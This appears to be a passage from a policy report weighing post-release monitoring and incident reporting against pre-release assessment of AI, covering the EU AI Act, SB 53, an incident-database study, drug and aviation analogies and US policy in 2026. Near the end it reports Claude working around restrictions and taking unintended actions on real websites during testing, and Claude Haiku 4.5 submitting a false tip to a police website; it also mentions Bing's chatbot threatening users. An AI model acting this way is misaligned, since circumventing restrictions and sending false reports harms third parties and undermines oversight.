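| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Catastrophic harm, injury or death from stolen weights or loss of control, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

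High-risk systems under the EU AI Act include software for hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. Article 72 requires their providers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout a system's life. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities.

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 113*, most of the law, including Articles 72 and 73, has applied since 2 August 2026. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. On a plain reading, the duty to report is already in force, but the rules defining which systems it covers are not yet.

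The amendment also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when those rules begin, unless their providers significantly change the design. A firm that starts selling recruitment software before December 2027 can keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting the new obligations. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. The European Union said it delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The exemption gives providers a reason to release products before the deadline and to avoid redesigning them later.

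A company that develops both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it will usually report incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, which passes the information to a national authority. The AI Office can inspect premises, order corrections and impose fines. A company ordered to correct a fault must describe what it has done, so the law addresses the last step of the chain, although the description comes from the company itself.

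The duty for the most capable general-purpose models took effect earlier, on 2 August 2025, and their providers could be fined from a year later. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, which members of the public can also submit.

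All three duties leave out most of the effects on society that advocates of monitoring worry about. A gradual fall in wages or in trust in the news is not a serious incident under any of them. Excessive flattery by an AI system counts as one only if someone traces a death or another serious harm to it. Biased hiring software may break discrimination law and so fall under Article 73, but its provider would first have to learn of the bias.

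### Signs of oversight in known incidents

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (May 2026), Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz looked for signs that companies already do what such rules require. They kept 480 of the 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, all from 2020 to 2026, after excluding categories such as scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and copyright disputes. They then used automated analysis to search the news reports and database entries for evidence of measures set out in the AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary American framework for managing AI risks.

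In 77.1% of the 480 incidents, the researchers found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires. They also found no evidence of a formal report for 82.9% of the incidents serious enough to fall under Article 73. Companies had recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of cases, but mostly in response to outside pressure. Companies' own monitoring uncovered only 24 of the incidents, and journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts uncovered the rest.

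The study describes many of these cases as "non-compliant", but Articles 72 and 73 did not yet apply to any of them. News reports also rarely mention internal procedures. For instance, the researchers found evidence of a data protection impact assessment in only 0.4% of incidents, but companies usually keep these documents private. The figures therefore measure publicly visible oversight, and the actual amount may be higher.

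The study's most striking result is that it rated 87.5% of internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the others. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that few incidents were detected internally and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general. A more basic problem is that the study used the way an incident came to light as one of its criteria for compliance, so internal detection already counted as a sign of monitoring. Much of the difference therefore follows from how the study defined compliance and does not show that monitoring improves a company's response.

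### Evidence from medicine and transport

The proposals rely on comparisons with older industries because there is so little direct evidence on AI. Stein and colleagues write that monitoring has been at least partly effective elsewhere, and that incident reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective actions follow it.

One of the reviews they cite, *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015), examined 43 studies. It found that hospitals had changed some procedures because of reports, which is the fourth step of the chain, a remedy. But it found little evidence of better outcomes for patients or of a change in hospital culture.

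Drug safety shows how many incidents can go unreported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared reported side effects with estimates of how many had occurred. In the median study, 94% went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Serious reactions were not reliably reported more often. In five hospital studies, the median share of them that went unreported was 95%.

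Drug regulators can find dangerous side effects even with few reports, because they know which substance a patient took and can compare reports across drugs. AI products are harder to identify. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name, so a complaint about "GPT-4o" does not identify the version that caused the problem. A reporting scheme for AI would need to record the version and time of use automatically, because most users could not supply them.

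The most encouraging comparison is with transport. Stein and colleagues write that accident investigation has sharply reduced deaths across modes of transport, though only in high-income countries. They cite a case study of the US National Transportation Safety Board, but a study of one agency cannot separate the effect of its investigations from that of better engines, radar and training. The adoption of the board's recommendations is easier to trace. By its own count, regulators and companies have adopted more than 80% of them, although the board cannot impose them.

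After a plane crash, investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board can examine the wreckage and the flight recorders. The European AI Office has the most similar powers for AI, since it can order companies to give it access to their systems, explain them and preserve records. But the AI Office can also fine the companies it investigates, while the safety board leaves penalties to other agencies.

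## Whether monitoring should add to or replace assessment before release

Incident reports arrive after the harm and cover only part of it, so a government that relies on monitoring must decide what else should protect people in the meantime. There are three positions:

1. Monitoring adds to pre-release assessment, which companies still have to carry out.
2. Monitoring carries most of the weight, and assessment plays a smaller, mostly voluntary part.
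3. Monitoring and after-the-fact law, such as product liability, replace compulsory assessment.

### Monitoring as one layer of several

The three main texts all support adding monitoring to testing before release, rather than replacing that testing. Stein and Dunlop also wrote that monitoring is "not a silver bullet".

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* uses the "Swiss cheese" model from safety engineering to explain how safeguards work together. Each safeguard is a slice with holes, and harm gets through only where the holes in every slice line up. The paper lists seven safeguards: binding codes of practice for developers, evaluations of datasets, evaluations of models, evaluations of specific uses, audits of legal compliance, disclosure of failures and incidents, and monitoring after release.

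Suppose that testing before release and monitoring after it each miss 20% of dangerous faults. If the two methods fail independently, only 4% of faults go undetected (0.2 × 0.2). If testers and monitors look for the same problems, however, monitors will miss most of what the testers missed, and the undetected share could approach 20%. Monitoring therefore adds most when it draws on different information from the tests, such as complaints from people the testers never consulted.

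Stein and Dunlop had earlier proposed a much stronger role for assessment. Their report for the institute, *Safe before sale* (2023), used 20 expert interviews to examine how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the riskiest medical devices. Manufacturers must prove that a device is safe and effective before they can sell it, and the FDA can inspect their data at will. Stein and Dunlop wanted a similar "approval gate" for foundation models, and a second one for applications in high-risk areas. If a regulator counted hiring as high-risk, both the model and the CV-ranking software built on it would need approval. After release, companies would have to restrict, suspend or retire a model that caused harm, and an ombudsman might collect complaints.

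Stein and Dunlop also noted that medical devices have narrow purposes, so an approval process designed for them may miss the systemic risks of a general-purpose model. They suggested heavier monitoring duties to compensate. Monitoring in their proposal is therefore partly a remedy for the weakness of the approval process before release.

In *Under the radar?*, the institute repeated its call to require approval before release, but considered current tests less practical for licensing than for exploring risks in general or investigating a particular model. If a company must pass a test to sell its product, it has a reason to train the model for that test. The institute cited Volkswagen, which admitted in 2015 that 11 million of its vehicles contained software for cheating emissions tests. Imperfect tests could also block safe models.

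### The case against compulsory approval

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to arguing that monitoring should replace assessment before release. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) adopts a classification by the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, in which risk analysis and precaution operate before a technology causes harm, while liability and resilience operate mainly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Marchant and Stevens that the first two approaches are "poorly suited to AI", because nobody can reliably determine its risks before deployment. They think liability works better, but note that the cause of a harm is hard to establish and that fear of lawsuits can discourage useful development.

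They prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Their measures include early warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful events, protection for whistleblowers and monitoring of how people use AI. They reject licences for building or distributing models and bans on open-weight models. Such rules would leave fewer providers, so a flaw in one model could affect a larger share of applications.

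Narayanan and Kapoor also expect customers to do much of the testing. They argue that an AI system will have to prove reliable on less important decisions before a company lets it make important ones. This is plausible for faults that the customer notices and is harmed by. An employer can easily tell whether CV-ranking software saves time, but has less reason to check whether it rejects good applicants because of their names.

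*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, responds to Derek Thompson's argument that AI's dangers justify restrictions on what companies can release. It accepts voluntary evaluation before release as a modest step that could give defenders time to prepare. But it objects to governments deciding which models the public may use, because this burdens companies that build a tool instead of the people who misuse it. It also estimates that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions could delay dangerous capabilities only briefly.

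A related proposal is to regulate uses of AI instead of models. The AI Now Institute (2024) concluded that FDA-style approval fits applications best, because a regulator can check whether a product is safe and effective for a specific purpose. It saw potentially intractable difficulties in applying such approval to foundation models. This argument concerns what to assess, and requiring approval for diagnostic software would still mean assessing it before release. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues that Britain should regulate models instead. He says the case for doing so in 2024 relied heavily on hypothetical future capabilities, but models have since become powerful enough to justify it.

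David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, defends a version of the third position. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks thinks product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI companies. Under product liability, people harmed by a defective product can sue its maker. The European Union has chosen strict liability, under which those people need not prove negligence, and its new rules start on 9 December 2026. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks suggested that fears of AI harming people were "becoming a panic".

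In an October post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks wrote that some ideas in a draft bill by Anthropic could be reasonable if they applied only to "true frontier companies". He objected that the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations would eventually include much smaller firms.

Opponents of approval also argue that delay can do harm. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, had said that the administration was considering releasing advanced models only once they were "proven safe", like drugs. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an article in the newsletter Out of Control, argues in response that delays in drug approval have themselves led to deaths. The FDA approved the heart drug propranolol three years after it became available in Europe, and took another ten years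 to approve it for high blood pressure. The article adds that large companies can afford long approval procedures more easily than start-ups, and that requiring official permission for software that generates speech may violate the US Constitution.

The delay argument is sound in principle, because people lose the benefits of a useful model while they wait. But the article compares the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model typically stays current. The drug figure covers everything from discovery to registration, so it is a poor guide to how long a review of a finished model would take. The article also supports voluntary testing. None of these opponents wants companies to stop testing. They disagree with Stein and Dunlop mainly about whether a government should require tests and be able to block a release.

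### How many people a rare harm reaches

An invented example shows what each approach can miss. Suppose that a chatbot seriously harms 1 in 100,000 users each week, for instance by persuading them to stop taking a medicine. The expected number of cases is:

Cases = users × weekly rate × weeks

If a chatbot has a fault that harms one in 100,000 users each week, a one-week trial with 10,000 users has about a 10% chance of producing at least one case. If the company then releases the chatbot to a billion people and takes eight weeks to detect and repair the fault, the chatbot will harm about 80,000 of them.

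| Release | Expected cases | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 users for one week | 0.1 | About 10% |
| 300,000 users for one week | 3 | About 95% |
| 1 million users for eight weeks | 80 | Almost 100% |
| 1 billion users for eight weeks | 80,000 | Almost 100% |

A small trial will probably miss the fault, and monitoring a full release will detect it only after people have been hurt. Every week of delay then harms another 10,000 people, so repairing the fault quickly matters as much as detecting it.

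The calculation assumes that everyone starts using the chatbot on the first day, that the risk is the same for all users and every week, and that one case does not make another more likely. Volunteers in a trial may be healthier or more experienced with AI than the public. If the chatbot endangers only people with a particular illness, even a large trial will not detect the danger if it includes no such people.

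Typically, 94% of drug side effects go unreported. If the same share of the 80 cases among a million users went unreported, the company would receive about five reports, which it could easily mistake for unrelated complaints.

Staged release is a compromise between the two approaches. In the example, a company that limited the release to a million users for the first eight weeks would harm 80 people instead of 80,000, if it found the fault in that time. But everyone else would have to wait for the benefits. Staged release also works poorly for gradual effects on society, because a million users may be too few to change wages or trust in the news.

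### Harms that monitoring finds too late

Some harms are too large or too permanent for a government to learn from the first case. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, note that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the 1986 disaster. Nine successes are weak evidence against a rare failure. Even if each flight had a 28% chance of disaster, nine in a row would succeed about one time in twenty (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). Months of harmless use of an AI model are similarly weak evidence that it will never contribute to a catastrophe.

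Open-weight models make the problem worse because nobody can recall the copies. Partnership on AI relays a suggestion that providers should judge open models by a stricter standard before release. Testers might, for example, fine-tune a model to behave as badly as possible. A provider can also offer the model through a hosted service first and publish the weights later, but even limited access carries risks. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company made it available to researchers on request.

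That case comes from *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a different response, that society prepare for dangerous capabilities it cannot keep from spreading. The paper divides the measures into avoidance, defence and remedy. Against AI-written emails that trick employees into revealing passwords, a company could make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance), train employees to recognise such emails (defence) and plant false documents on its servers to mislead thieves (remedy). For election manipulation, the paper's remedies include rerunning the election.

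Bernardi and colleagues expect controls on models to become less effective as training gets cheaper. The computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. But Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls. Adaptation takes time, which controls can provide, and monitoring can show where adaptation is most urgent.

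Anthropic used staged release for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, it gave access only to selected organisations, which were to use the model to secure their software. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but said it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

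The early access gave defenders about two months. It also depended on assessment, because Anthropic had to discover the hacking ability before release to know to restrict access. Security specialists are not typical users, so their experience could reveal little about effects on the wider public. Kapoor and Narayanan call the programme important but insufficient, since schools, hospitals and small government agencies also need better defences.

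### Acting before change becomes difficult

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new but cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and organisations depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Monitoring addresses only the lack of knowledge. If most large employers have reorganised their personnel departments around recruitment software before monitoring shows that it is unfair, they will resist giving it up.

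AI may leave political institutions less time to respond. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, writes that models could hardly program four years earlier but now write most of the software at the big AI developers. He compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree that takes a full day to say hello.

Collingridge himself preferred technologies and decisions that people can correct later. For AI, this supports staged release and legal powers to withdraw a product. The US Federal Trade Commission has several times ordered companies to delete models or data. In 2023, the commission made the pharmacy chain Rite Aid delete its facial recognition models and banned the company from using the technology for five years, as the Ada Lovelace Institute describes. Such powers work only while someone still controls the model.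 In Rite Aid's case, the order also came after the company had used the software on its customers.

### The dispute over waiting for evidence

Monitoring can also become an excuse for delay if governments refuse to act until it has proved harm. Bommasani and colleagues, in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers commit to far-reaching measures. Casper and colleagues replied that the available evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study what is easy to measure. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for instance, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies also demanded more evidence in order to postpone regulation.

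Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with AI, just as a ban on an ingredient limits what food companies can sell. Process rules govern how developers work and what they document, like the requirement that food companies print nutrition facts. They argue that a lack of evidence can justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules, because process rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including third-party risk assessments, monitoring reports and incident reporting. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025, only the European Union required monitoring reports.

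Bommasani and colleagues also called for evaluation, monitoring and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues criticise them for not saying what regulators should do. The objection therefore applies to governments that wait until monitoring is finished before they act. It is not an argument against a duty to monitor or for dropping assessment.

The remaining dispute is over how much evidence a government needs before it blocks a release. Casper and colleagues concede that process rules could lead to stricter ones, but argue that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers.

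### Harm during testing and internal use

Monitoring that starts at release cannot detect what happens earlier. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

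In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) and other coverage, the website's operators marked the tip as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The model was already on the market, so even monitoring after release can miss harm if it covers only customers' use.

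These incidents also complicate the case for assessment, because testing itself can cause harm. Remedies include isolating the tests better and monitoring models as soon as a company starts using them internally. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* goes further, arguing that states should intervene before companies develop potentially dangerous systems. Intervening that early would help with dangers that arise inside a company, but officials would know even less about a model's effects on society than they do at release.

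### US policy in late 2026

The United States has moved towards assessment before release. In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), a Lawfare analysis, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

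The withdrawal shows that a government can remove a hosted model after release, at least for a few weeks. It is harder to judge what the framework protects against, because officials would not disclose its details, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Thirty days of access could help officials find dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking, but could not show them how a model affects employment or elections, because the public would not yet be using it.

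Amodei wants Congress to pass binding rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve their own interests.

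These proposals concentrate on severe misuse and loss of control. A compulsory risk assessment could include a forecast of job losses, but none of the measures listed would collect data on employment after release. Product liability, which Sacks prefers, would not fill this gap either. A patient whom a chatbot persuaded to stop taking medicine might be able to sue, but a translator whose pay has fallen because thousands of clients now use AI would struggle to name a defective product or a company that caused the loss.
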